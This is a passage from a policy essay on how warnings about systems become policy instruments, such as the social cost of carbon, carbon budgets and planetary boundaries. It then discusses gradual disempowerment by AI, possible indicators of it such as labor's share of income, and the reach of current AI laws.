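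For illustration, if the expected loss were worth $50 trillion today and preventing it required cutting emissions by 500 billion tonnes, the social cost of carbon would be $100 per tonne. Pindyck's own results were $200 or more, but $80 to $100 when he dropped outliers and kept only the most confident experts. The experts disagreed widely and the method still needs a discount rate, so it replaces one kind of guesswork with a more visible kind.

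The economists Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock replied in 2017 that regulators need some estimate, and that the models are still a workable way to produce one. A critic can at least change one assumption in a model and see how the estimate changes, which a survey of opinions doesn't allow. EPA's 2023 method addresses part of the critique by basing its damage estimates on data about crops, deaths and energy use. At a 2 percent discount rate, its three approaches gave values between about $190 and $200. This agreement is reassuring, but all three extrapolate from past weather and modest warming to temperatures humans have never experienced, so they could share the same error.

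### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

President Trump disbanded the interagency group for the second time on January 20, 2025, and withdrew its estimates. He ordered agencies that valued emissions to return to the 2003 instructions, with their higher discount rates and domestic focus. Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, went further in May. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), he told agencies that the cases in which they would need to value emissions in money would be "few to none". He wrote that they should consider greenhouse gases only as far as a law plainly required, and that they should not assign emissions a monetary value even when courts made them quantify the tonnes emitted.

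Clark's stated reason was uncertainty about the discount rate, future growth and population, new technology, and the link between climate and the economy. He also questioned how far human emissions were changing the climate at all. Most of this list resembles Pindyck's, but Pindyck concluded that the official value was probably too low. Clark argued that an uncertain dollar figure would mislead the public when set beside firmer costs. The Ninth Circuit had addressed that argument in 2008, since leaving carbon out of a total also implies a value for it. Clark told agencies to ask the Department of Justice about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow a ruling in other cases, if an appeals court required them to price emissions.

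In February 2026 EPA repealed the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, along with all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The finding had required EPA to regulate emissions from new vehicles. EPA's analysis of the repeal projected 8.3 billion tonnes of additional emissions by 2055 but did not estimate the damage in dollars. It also left out the health effects of other exhaust pollution.

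EPA's main scenario for its climate rollback showed a net loss. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) report in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* that savings of $1.3 trillion, mostly from cheaper vehicles, were outweighed by nearly $1.5 trillion in extra spending on fuel, repairs and other items. EPA also modeled three scenarios that assumed cheaper fuel or counted only the first two and a half years of fuel costs. These showed net benefits of about $250 billion to $920 billion.

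At $190 a tonne, the extra emissions would do about $1.6 trillion of damage, which would turn all four scenarios into losses. At $51 the damage would be about $420 billion, and two scenarios would still show a gain. At $8 it would be $66 billion, and three scenarios would still show a gain. Here the social cost of carbon would have changed the sign of the result, which it almost never did in Hahn and Ritz's sample. It might not have changed the decision, because EPA based the repeal on legal arguments and went ahead even though its main scenario already showed a loss.

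One of those arguments was that regulating vehicles is futile. EPA wrote that even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would affect global temperature by less than the margin of error. The physics supports this for the repealed standards, since 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions cause less than four-thousandths of a degree of warming. But at EPA's own earlier price for carbon, that warming would do $1.6 trillion in damage to the world economy over centuries, which the temperature figure alone does not show.

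EPA now argues that the relevant section of the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects. *Eliminating the Foundation*, a Harvard legal analysis (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), points out that the Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in 2007. The Court held that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Act and that American vehicles make "a meaningful contribution" to their concentration.

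States, cities, health groups and others have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, the main challengers asked for a delay in April so that EPA could first answer requests to reconsider. They complained that the final rule relied on modeling the public had no chance to comment on. The repeal took effect that month. In August, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on the climate-skeptic blog Watts Up With That?, complained that the court had still not scheduled written arguments on the substance. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case remained undecided on November 19.

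EPA repealed the 2024 carbon standards for power plants on September 14 and proposed to remove the remaining greenhouse gas standards, according to *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges* (Jones, 2026). Environmental groups and states have sued over that repeal too.

### Why Britain stopped estimating the damage

The British government also used to value carbon by the damage it does. In 2009 it switched to prices derived from its emissions targets. Estimates of the damage varied so widely that officials could use them to justify very different policies, and the Climate Change Act had just made national targets binding. Once the law limited total emissions, officials mainly needed to know the cheapest way to meet the limit.

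A target-consistent price is the cost of the most expensive cut that the country needs to make. Suppose Britain has to cut 100 million tonnes a year and has three options:

| Option | Possible cut (million tonnes) | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | 50 | £30 |
| Heat pumps | 40 | £70 |
| Carbon capture | 30 | £120 |

The first two options provide 90 million tonnes, so the country needs another 10 million from carbon capture, which sets the price at £120 a tonne. With a target of 80 million tonnes, the price would be £70. (All figures are illustrative.) A ministry planning a road or a hospital then applies the £120 price to the emissions the project would cause. If the ministry can avoid a tonne for £90, it should, because avoiding that tonne elsewhere would cost £120.

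This method doesn't require a damage function or assumptions about the year 2200. It does require forecasts of what heat pumps and carbon capture will cost. These can be badly wrong, but people find out within years rather than centuries. The price also depends on the target. After Parliament adopted the net zero target in 2019, the government raised its central value to about £245 for a tonne emitted in 2021, rising to £378 by 2050.

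However, such a price cannot show whether the target is sensible. If Parliament chose a foolishly strict target, the price would rise and make expensive cuts look worthwhile. The American method is meant to assess whether a target is sensible, a question Britain left to Parliament, but it has to rely on much weaker evidence.

### Orders, laws and how long a number lasts

While it was in force, the social cost of carbon met all five conditions for a policy lever. It was addressed to agencies, which could estimate the tonnes of emissions a rule would affect, and it gave them a price for each tonne. Each rule was assessed on its own costs and benefits, so no one had to divide up a limit. The cost-benefit orders required agencies to calculate and weigh the number, but an agency could still adopt a rule whose costs exceeded its benefits or drop one whose benefits exceeded its costs.

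Congress never wrote the social cost of carbon into law, so presidents could withdraw or restore it without a vote there. An executive order withdrew it in 2017, a second in 2021 re-established the working group, which brought it back, and a third withdrew it again in 2025. Removing the endangerment finding took much longer because the finding rests on the Clean Air Act. EPA had to publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a final rule, which took until February 2026, and judges can still overturn the rule.

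Some American states have put the social cost of carbon on a firmer footing by writing it into law. Washington's 2019 clean electricity law requires utilities to count it when they plan new power supplies, using the values in a 2016 federal document at a 2.5 percent discount rate. The federal government has withdrawn that document, but this does not change the state's law. In 2023 Minnesota's legislature told the state's utility regulator to use the values in EPA's draft. New York's 2019 climate law required the state's environment department to set its own value. Each of these laws applies only to agencies and utilities within its state, so they can't replace a federal value in rules for cars or appliances.

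Other governments have their own versions. The Netherlands, Finland and Italy were using a global value by 2011, according to a review that Hahn and Ritz cite, and Canada adopted new values based on EPA's work in 2023. France, like Britain, derives its price from its climate target. The British price depends on the Climate Change Act, so repealing the Act would also remove the reason for the price, but repeal would require a vote in Parliament.

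Because the social cost of carbon depends on executive orders, it is also easy to restore. The next president could re-establish the working group and have it adopt the $190 figure. After Biden re-established the group in 2021, it reinstated the Obama values, adjusted for inflation, within weeks. The endangerment finding may be harder to restore. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program expects that if the courts accept that the Clean Air Act gives EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, later administrations could not regulate them under the Act either. A restored social cost of carbon would then apply to far fewer rules, unless Congress passed a new law.

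## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares thirteen attempts to bring a diagnosis or its numbers into policy. It includes the Montreal Protocol because it is the clearest success, although it did not come from a model of a whole system. It leaves out Meadows's leverage points because they are a guide to intervening rather than a warning. The last two columns grade the evidence that each attempt changed particular decisions (instrumental use) or how people think (conceptual use).

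| Case | Addressee | Measurable quantity | Limit or price | Sharing rule | Required use | Instrumental use | Conceptual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Dynamics | Partly | Yes | No | Not needed | No | Some | Some |
| C-ROADS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Weak | Some |
| The Limits to Growth | No | Partly | No | No | No | None found | Strong |
| Global 2000 Report | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Weak | Some |
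| Planetary boundaries | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | None found | Strong |
| National shares of the boundaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Weak | Some |
| Company climate targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Some | Some |
| Global risk reports | No | No | No | No | No | None found | Weak |
| British risk register | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Some | Some |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | Not assessed |
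| Global carbon budget | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Some | Strong |
| British carbon budgets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | Strong |
| Social cost of carbon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Some | Some |

### The doubtful scores

The social cost of carbon met every condition that applied to it, yet the evidence that it changed decisions is modest. Hahn and Ritz made a rough estimate for its early years. For 43 policies, agencies had published figures on the options they rejected. Adding carbon changed which option had the highest net benefit in 12 of the 43, or 28 percent. Agencies chose the top-ranked option 58 percent of the time and each of the others about 11 percent of the time, so coming first seemed to raise an option's chances by 47 percentage points:

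share of decisions changed = 0.47 × 0.28 ≈ 0.13

That is about one decision in eight, and the true share may well be lower. Most of these policies were Department of Energy efficiency standards, and the law requires the department to consider the nation's need to save energy. Counting carbon tends to favor stricter standards, but officials may have chosen those standards for the energy savings alone.

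Planetary boundaries score "strong" for conceptual use because of the research they inspired and the European Union's formal objective. *The story of Planetary Boundaries* (2024), published by the Stockholm Resilience Centre, where Rockström worked when he proposed them, describes growing adoption in business, finance, policy and civil society. But Hurley and Tittensor, in *The uptake of the biosphere integrity planetary boundary concept*, found relatively few references to the biosphere boundary in environmental reports by European and North American governments and by international biodiversity bodies.

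CONCITO's *Planetary Politics* credits calculations of national shares with helping to set national environmental targets and budgets. It introduces a comparison of ten studies, but the comparison names no official target that depends on such a calculation, which is why the rating is "weak". The German research organization adelphi led another study of how a government could apply the framework, for example when updating its national sustainability strategy.

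Meeting the required-use condition almost guarantees instrumental use, because officials who must use a number are already using it, so the other four conditions are a fairer test. Only company targets clearly meet all four while leaving participation voluntary, and their effect on emissions seems to be modest and slow.

### Numbers, addressees and procedures

Planetary boundaries and carbon budgets both drew wide attention in 2009. That April, teams led by Myles Allen at Oxford and Malte Meinshausen in Potsdam published papers in *Nature* on how much carbon dioxide people could emit for a given amount of warming. Both ideas set numerical limits without an agreed way to divide them up.

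Governments had already asked a question that the carbon budget could answer. *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2020) uses drafts, review comments and interviews to trace how the budget entered the IPCC's assessment of 2013–14. When work on that assessment began in 2009, several governments wanted to know what it would take to keep warming below specific levels, usually 2°C. None showed interest in a carbon budget as such. One chapter's authors proposed it, partly because they needed something new to make the chapter relevant. The IPCC's 2007 assessment had not used the concept. *Taking science by surprise* examines the IPCC's later report on 1.5°C, which the United Nations climate convention had requested. No comparable request preceded the planetary boundaries.

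This comparison suggests that an existing demand for a number matters more than the number itself. But the two cases also differ in other ways. Carbon dioxide is one quantity that mixes through the whole atmosphere, whereas the boundaries cover nine processes, some of them mostly local. *A history of the global carbon budget* (Lahn, 2020) explains that scientists had also designed the carbon budget to connect research with policy.

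The form of the carbon budget probably helped as well. The activist Bill McKibben had named his organization 350.org after a carbon dioxide concentration of 350 parts per million, which Rockström's group also chose as its climate boundary. In 2012 McKibben switched to campaigning with the carbon budget, although his aims had not changed and no procedure required the switch. People can compare a budget directly with the carbon in coal, oil and gas reserves, which makes it obvious that much of the fuel has to stay in the ground.

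The British risk register resembles the global risk reports but assigns each risk to a department. That seems to have helped a little. Officials stockpiled equipment and drafted an emergency bill, though most pandemic plans were still inadequate. Assigning risks to departments may not be the only reason they acted, because a government is also more likely to act on its own assessment than on a report from Davos.

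Models built for a client seem more likely to be used regularly, but they do not necessarily change decisions. American officials relied for years on one such model, C-ROADS, but none has named a negotiating position that it changed. Forrester wrote *Urban Dynamics* without any particular decision in mind, yet it apparently persuaded Lowell's school board to turn down a cheap building.

A number is therefore not enough to get a warning used, and it may not be necessary for a single decision, since Lowell acted without a numerical limit. An addressee is not enough either, since President Carter himself requested the *Global 2000 Report*. An existing procedure best explains why the social cost of carbon was used, because agencies already had to compare costs and benefits. But the Montreal Protocol and Britain's Climate Change Act created their own procedures, and the five conditions cannot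 explain why governments agreed to create them.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied what makes scientific advice effective in water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that advice must be salient (relevant to a choice its audience faces), credible (technically believable) and legitimate (produced by a process the audience considers fair). Advice that falls too low on any one of these is likely to fail. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) likewise concludes that efforts work better when they strengthen all three at once.

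Relevance overlaps with having an addressee, but a warning can reach the right body and still be irrelevant to it. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the governments in the biodiversity treaty largely ignored because they had little interest in the questions it addressed.

Credibility and legitimacy depend on who is judging, so they cannot be determined from a proposal's features alone. Lowell's leaders believed a model that HUD's econometricians rejected. The Latin American scientists who heard about World3 in 1971 objected that it would make existing inequalities permanent, and more accurate data would not have resolved that objection. Developing countries had a similar complaint about the early IPCC, which included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

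Cash and colleagues also found that strengthening one quality can weaken another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more relevant but look less independent. Alfeld's model was highly relevant to its client, the Florida developer, and that gave officials at the permit hearings reason to distrust it.

This account's weakness is that it can explain almost any failure after the fact. Cash and colleagues do not say how much credibility or legitimacy is enough, and they expect the amount to vary between issues and over time. To test it, someone would have to measure the audience's views before the decision.

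### Kingdon and the timing of proposals

The political scientist John Kingdon studied the American federal government to try to explain why policies change when they do. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) summarizes his theory that attention to a problem, a workable proposal and politicians' willingness to act develop largely separately, and that major change happens when all three come together during a brief "window of opportunity". Because attention can shift quickly but a proposal for major change takes years or decades to develop, the proposal has to exist before the window opens.

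Britain's Climate Change Act fits this well. Carter and Childs, in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, trace it to a conversation in late 2004 between two campaigners, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, at Friends of the Earth's London office. The government had promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2010 and seemed likely to miss that target. Worthington also thought that a target for a single year was the wrong kind. If emissions start at 100 and fall by 2 a year, they reach 80 in the tenth year and total 890 over the ten years. If they stay at 100 for nine years and drop to 80 in the tenth, they total 980, but both paths meet the target. Worthington wanted five-year budgets that would count every year's emissions.

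Williams drafted a two-page bill in early 2005. That December the Conservatives elected David Cameron as leader, and he used the environment to modernize the party's image. In September 2006 Cameron called for a climate bill alongside the director of Friends of the Earth, and within six weeks the Labour government announced one. By November, 412 of the 646 MPs had signed a motion supporting the idea. MPs passed the Act in 2008 by 463 votes to 3. Childs helped organize the campaign, so this is partly an insider's account, but David Miliband, the environment secretary at the time, also publicly credited the group.

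Timing also helps explain other cases. Officials had an emergency bill ready when COVID-19 reached Britain, but they could not write good plans for shielding vulnerable people in a few weeks. Carter received recommendations based on the *Global 2000 Report* just as his chance to act on them was ending.

Kingdon's theory is much better at explaining a policy window afterward than at predicting one. Cairney complains that most scholars apply it superficially, which makes it hard to accumulate evidence for or against it. Carter and Jacobs found in *Explaining Radical Policy Change* that the British window stayed open far longer than the theory suggests. Researchers can at least take from Kingdon's theory the advice to have a proposal ready.

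### Interests before and after adoption

The British campaign also had favorable economic conditions. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) point to the long decline of the coal industry, which the 1990 privatization of electricity sped up. They also credit the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change, with convincing business leaders to support action. A coal industry at its former strength might have resisted the bill much harder.

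Friends of the Earth groups then promoted similar laws elsewhere in Europe, which comes close to testing how the same form of law fares against different interests. In Hungary, more than 400 civil society groups and parliament's environment committee supported a draft bill, but the government, facing strong opposition from the fossil fuel lobby, withdrew it just before the April 2010 election. This fits the explanation based on interests, although the financial crisis had also pushed climate change down the agenda across Europe.

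The social cost of carbon offers a clearer contrast because its form was the same on President Biden's last day in office as on the day his successor withdrew it. "Interests" here has to include beliefs about climate change and regulation as well as money. Hahn and Ritz add that the measure may have appealed to the Obama administration because it gave the appearance of action, and that Congress may have tolerated it because it had so little effect.

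Britain is the best evidence that legal form matters. The 2010 target already had an addressee, a quantity and a limit, but no comparable law bound ministers to it. After the Climate Change Act came into force, judges twice found the government's plans unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones. Challengers could not have brought those cases on the same grounds without the Act.

Interests seem to largely decide whether a government accepts a binding number, while form matters more afterward, when a less willing government would like to ignore it. The two overlap, because bargaining also shapes the form. Friends of the Earth also wanted annual limits, but Miliband called them "silly" because one cold winter could break them. To prevent a row, the campaigners avoided saying how Britain should meet its targets and did not rule out nuclear power.

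Parliament therefore accepted a total before anyone knew exactly whose emissions would fall. Leaving the shares undecided can make a limit easier to adopt, and British ministers had the authority to fill in the details later. The Paris Agreement also left the shares open, but nobody has the authority to set them.

### What a number leaves out

Converting a diagnosis of a system into a number can leave out parts of the system and how they interact. In *The Limits to Growth*, solving one problem often let growth continue until it ran into another. A carbon budget covers one gas, so it draws attention to fossil fuels and away from methane.

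Some scenarios for meeting temperature limits rely on burning crops for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* cites research that found these scenarios made the technology look like a legitimate option while potentially obscuring others. The crops need land and often fertilizer, so a country could stay within its carbon budget by further exceeding its share of the boundaries for land and nitrogen.

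Policymakers also tend to treat numbers as more certain than the scientists who produced them did. The IPCC's first assessment compared gases by converting them into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide over three time horizons, which it offered for discussion. The choice of horizon matters because methane breaks down quickly. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but only about 30 over a century. If a government can afford to prevent either one tonne of methane or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which option looks better depends on the horizon. Negotiators nevertheless adopted the conversion as if it were a fact about the climate and used it to calculate national commitments and trade carbon credits.

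Lahn describes these measures as boundary objects, which different groups can use together without agreeing on their exact meaning. The term is unrelated to planetary boundaries. Another boundary object is the two-degree limit, which the European Union trusted as a scientific finding while most researchers considered it a political choice. This ambiguity helped people cooperate, but it also hid the judgment about how much risk to accept.

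A table of figures can obscure a choice about fairness in the same way. In 2007 the IPCC published figures for how much developed countries would have to cut emissions to meet the two-degree limit, which became known as the Bali Box after the conference where negotiators used them. Any such figure implies one for everyone else. As an illustration, if world emissions must fall from 100 to 90 and developed countries cut theirs from 50 to 35, the rest can rise only from 50 to 55. The scientists who produced the box later published figures for developing countries too, and a dispute over fairness followed, which Lahn and Sundqvist attribute to negotiators realizing that the box combined science with political considerations and moral judgments.

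Concentrating on one number also takes time and money from other problems. Friends of the Earth closed many of its other campaigns to work on the climate bill, and its work on food and farming suffered. The group probably could not have won the Act otherwise. Afterward its staff disagreed about whether to help implement the Act or return to nature and biodiversity, and they chose campaigns on rainforests and the food chain.

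### How far thirteen cases can go

Thirteen cases are too few to separate the effects of five yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 32 ways. The cases also overlap, since five deal mainly with climate change, and British carbon budgets, C-ROADS and company targets all draw on the same temperature goals. Another reader could reasonably change several of the scores.

Famous cases are also a biased sample, because policy instruments often become famous by succeeding. Suppose researchers sent 40 well-designed limits to ministries, governments adopted three, and everyone forgot the other 37. Someone comparing only the famous cases would conclude that well-designed limits always succeed. A better sample would include every warning sent to a particular ministry over some period, even those that officials never answered.

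The cases have also had different amounts of time to influence policy. *The Limits to Growth* has had more than half a century, and most of its influence has been through people whose recollections nobody can check. Planetary boundaries have had 17 years. The two-degree limit had no instrumental use 17 years after Nordhaus's 1975 working paper on controlling carbon dioxide. The climate convention that governments adopted in 1992 promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but gave no temperature.

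## Research on structural risks from AI and the instruments it lacks

Research on structural risks from AI is younger than any of these cases. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that analysts were sorting the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which people use it unethically. Both categories focus on the last person or system in a chain of causes. A structural risk comes from how AI changes the situation in which people compete and make decisions, so it would stay about the same if any one of them behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

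The European railways before the First World War are a historical example of structural risk. Because their timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped to bring on the war even though the trains worked as intended. Historians still debate how much the timetables mattered. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it helped one country find another's hidden missiles, the second country would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

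Competition can also cause what looks like an accident. The Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

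Later work has kept the category but done less with it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks as harms that no person or AI intends and that develop slowly enough to leave time to counteract them. It leaves them out of scope because a single technical solution is unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar category, "systemic risks", for dangers that arise from widespread use of AI.

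### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a structural risk. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems have also needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and so had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, the systems will no longer need people, and people may then lose much of their power to steer them.

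Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and the rest from company profits. A general strike that halves the taxes on wages and spending costs it 40 percent of its revenue. If AI takes over most work and the proportions reverse, the same strike costs it 10 percent. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them. Police and soldiers can also refuse an order, which automated forces might not do.

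This can happen without any AI system seizing power. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit lobbying for rules that make replacement easier, which creates a reinforcing loop. Attempts to correct one system can also weaken another. If the state taxes AI to support unemployed citizens, it protects their incomes but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

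People might stay rich and lose only their say over the economy's direction. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food. Each step of the argument is plausible, but most of it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than measurements. The oil states are the best evidence, but they differ from other countries in many ways besides their revenue.

### Whom the proposals address

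Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, but they suggest four groups of responses. They seldom name the body that should act, so the bodies in the last column are inferred from who has the authority.

| Response | Examples | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the loss of influence | AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of laws | Statistical agencies and researchers |
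| Limit AI's influence | Required human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, progressive taxes on AI revenue | Legislatures, regulators and tax authorities |
| | Norms against overly autonomous AI | No one in particular |
| Strengthen people's influence | Faster and more representative democratic procedures | Parliaments |
| | AI outputs that people can understand, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests | Regulators and AI developers |
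| Align whole systems | Research on how people can keep influence in a society full of AI | Researchers and their funders |

The tax on AI-generated revenue comes closest to a policy instrument, because a legislature could adopt it and it would make replacing people more expensive. But someone would have to decide which revenue AI generated. If software drafts a law firm's contracts and its lawyers correct and sign them, the firm's accounts don't show how much of the revenue came from each.

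Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind countries that don't.

### Labor's share of income

Labor's share of national income is the best-established candidate for an indicator. Kulveit and colleagues write that it has stayed at around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. Current official measures are lower. Pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Commerce Department data reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). At that level, 2026 would be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are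 Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labor's share at 52.8 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This measure covers only businesses outside farming, about three-quarters of the economy, and includes an estimate of what self-employed owners earn for their own work. Labor's share would therefore break a 50 percent limit on one official measure but not on the other.

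Congress is the nearest thing to an addressee. It could raise the minimum wage, make it easier to form unions, or tax wages less and capital more. But it cannot set the share, which depends on three quantities:

labor share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in the business sector rose at an annual rate of 2.4 percent, output per hour at 1.2 percent and prices at 7.4 percent. The labor share therefore fell at an annual rate of about 6 percent, or 1.5 percent in the quarter, from 53.7 to 52.9 percent. It would have risen if prices had not. People also worked slightly more hours than in the previous quarter, so this record low is poor evidence that AI was replacing them. AI may have made it harder for workers to win raises that keep up with prices, but the labor share cannot show whether it did.

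Past values don't provide an obvious limit either. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech by Barr of the Federal Reserve, who said that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, long before current AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. The share is now below both ranges. Yet nobody has shown that Americans lost a corresponding amount of control over their government or economy when it fell below 60 percent. A fall below 54 percent could reasonably trigger an official inquiry into the cause, but there is no good case yet for obliging Congress to restore the share to a particular level.

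A limit would also be hard to divide among employers. A nursing home spends most of its income on staff and a power station spends little, so a uniform minimum would force the power station to hire people it doesn't need. A tax would avoid this problem, as a carbon price does. The Bureau publishes the share every quarter, but Congress doesn't have to do anything in response.

Even a well-chosen limit might protect the wrong thing. If a bank keeps all its loan officers but they approve whatever the software recommends, labor's share of income stays the same while the decisions pass to AI. A chief executive's salary also counts as labor income, so labor's share can stay steady while most workers get less of it. If the government took 10 percent of national income from the owners of AI companies and gave it to households, those households would have more to spend, but labor's share would not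 change.

### AI's share of public decisions

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces. One such measure would be the share of public decisions that AI makes. It is clearer who would act on this measure, since a government can give orders to its own agencies.

The difficulty is deciding what to count. Suppose a benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year. Software decides 60,000 alone and recommends a decision on another 30,000, which officials then approve, and officials decide the remaining 10,000 themselves. AI's share is 60 percent if only the first group counts and 90 percent if the second does too. An auditor could learn more by hiding the recommendation from officials in a random sample of cases. If they reject 20 percent of claims on their own and 30 percent when they see the recommendation, the software is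 influencing decisions that the agency records as human. (All figures are illustrative.)

With an agreed definition, this indicator could meet all five conditions. A legislature could forbid AI from deciding prison sentences, allow it to decide most parking fines, set a separate limit for each agency and have auditors check the results. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Because of the word "solely", an agency could avoid this restriction by having an official approve every automated decision.

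A percentage would also count a parking fine and a military strike as one decision each. It would leave out the advice ministers get from AI before they propose a law, which may matter more than thousands of benefit claims. There is no evidence that citizens lose control at 30 percent, or at 90. A limit could even do harm if officials decide more slowly or less fairly than the software they replace.

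### Measuring influence directly

Researchers have begun to define the loss of influence. They need a definition because, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains, gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal framework, even for military AI alone, and the changes may be too subtle to detect before people have given up authority.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human agency from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence. The scale is conceptual shorthand, because any score depends on a judgment about which kinds of influence matter. It also doesn't specify how the distribution of influence affects the score, so a country where a hundred people controlled all AI could score high or low.

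*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) has a more exact definition for one person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified form:

disempowerment = value the person could have secured alone − value expected after relying on the advice

Both values are measured against the person's original goals. If someone could have secured a value of 100 alone and can now expect 90, the index is 10. Good advice lowers the index. The index doesn't account for the AI changing what the person wants. It also can't simply be added up across a population, because political influence is partly relative. If AI makes every citizen equally better at lobbying, nobody gains influence over the others.

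*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies patterns of disempowerment in real use of AI assistants. It distinguishes disempowerment from deference, since people who follow good advice may be getting what they want. An audit of the benefits agency would need the same distinction. The paper also connects individual use to the argument about whole societies. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects people's values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still do part of it.

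### What AI laws reach

The main laws on advanced AI regulate models and the companies that develop them.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Harm it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | General-purpose models, presumed covered above 10^25 computing operations in training | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Large effects on health, safety, security, rights or "society as a whole" |
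| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for developers that have over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Severe incidents |
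| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Severe incidents |

Gradual disempowerment falls outside California's definition of catastrophe because it involves no single incident. The EU's definition is worded broadly enough to include it, but covers only risks specific to the most capable models. The code of practice that developers can follow to comply names four risks for every developer to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to the cultural part of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues. Testing a model for all four risks would not tell its developer how many employers will use it to replace staff.

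Thresholds based on computing power or revenue also don't measure how heavily a country depends on a model. Every tax office in a country could rely on one small model that falls below every threshold in the table. A different part of the EU Act regulates AI by how it is used, with requirements, including human oversight, for systems in areas such as hiring, public benefits and the courts. But these requirements apply to each system separately, so a government could automate most of its decisions with systems that all comply.

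The laws do address one structural problem, competitive pressure among developers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that reducing the risk of accidents requires changing competitive pressures as well as technology, and that countries often do this through regulation and liability. When all large developers must publish a safety framework, a careful developer is at less of a disadvantage. The laws apply only within their own jurisdictions, so they do little about competition between countries.

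*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) offers a way to grade policies on societal risks such as job displacement, inequality and the erosion of trust. The top grade requires a comprehensive framework with public engagement and social impact assessments, but a country could earn it without setting any limits.

### Where climate is a poor guide

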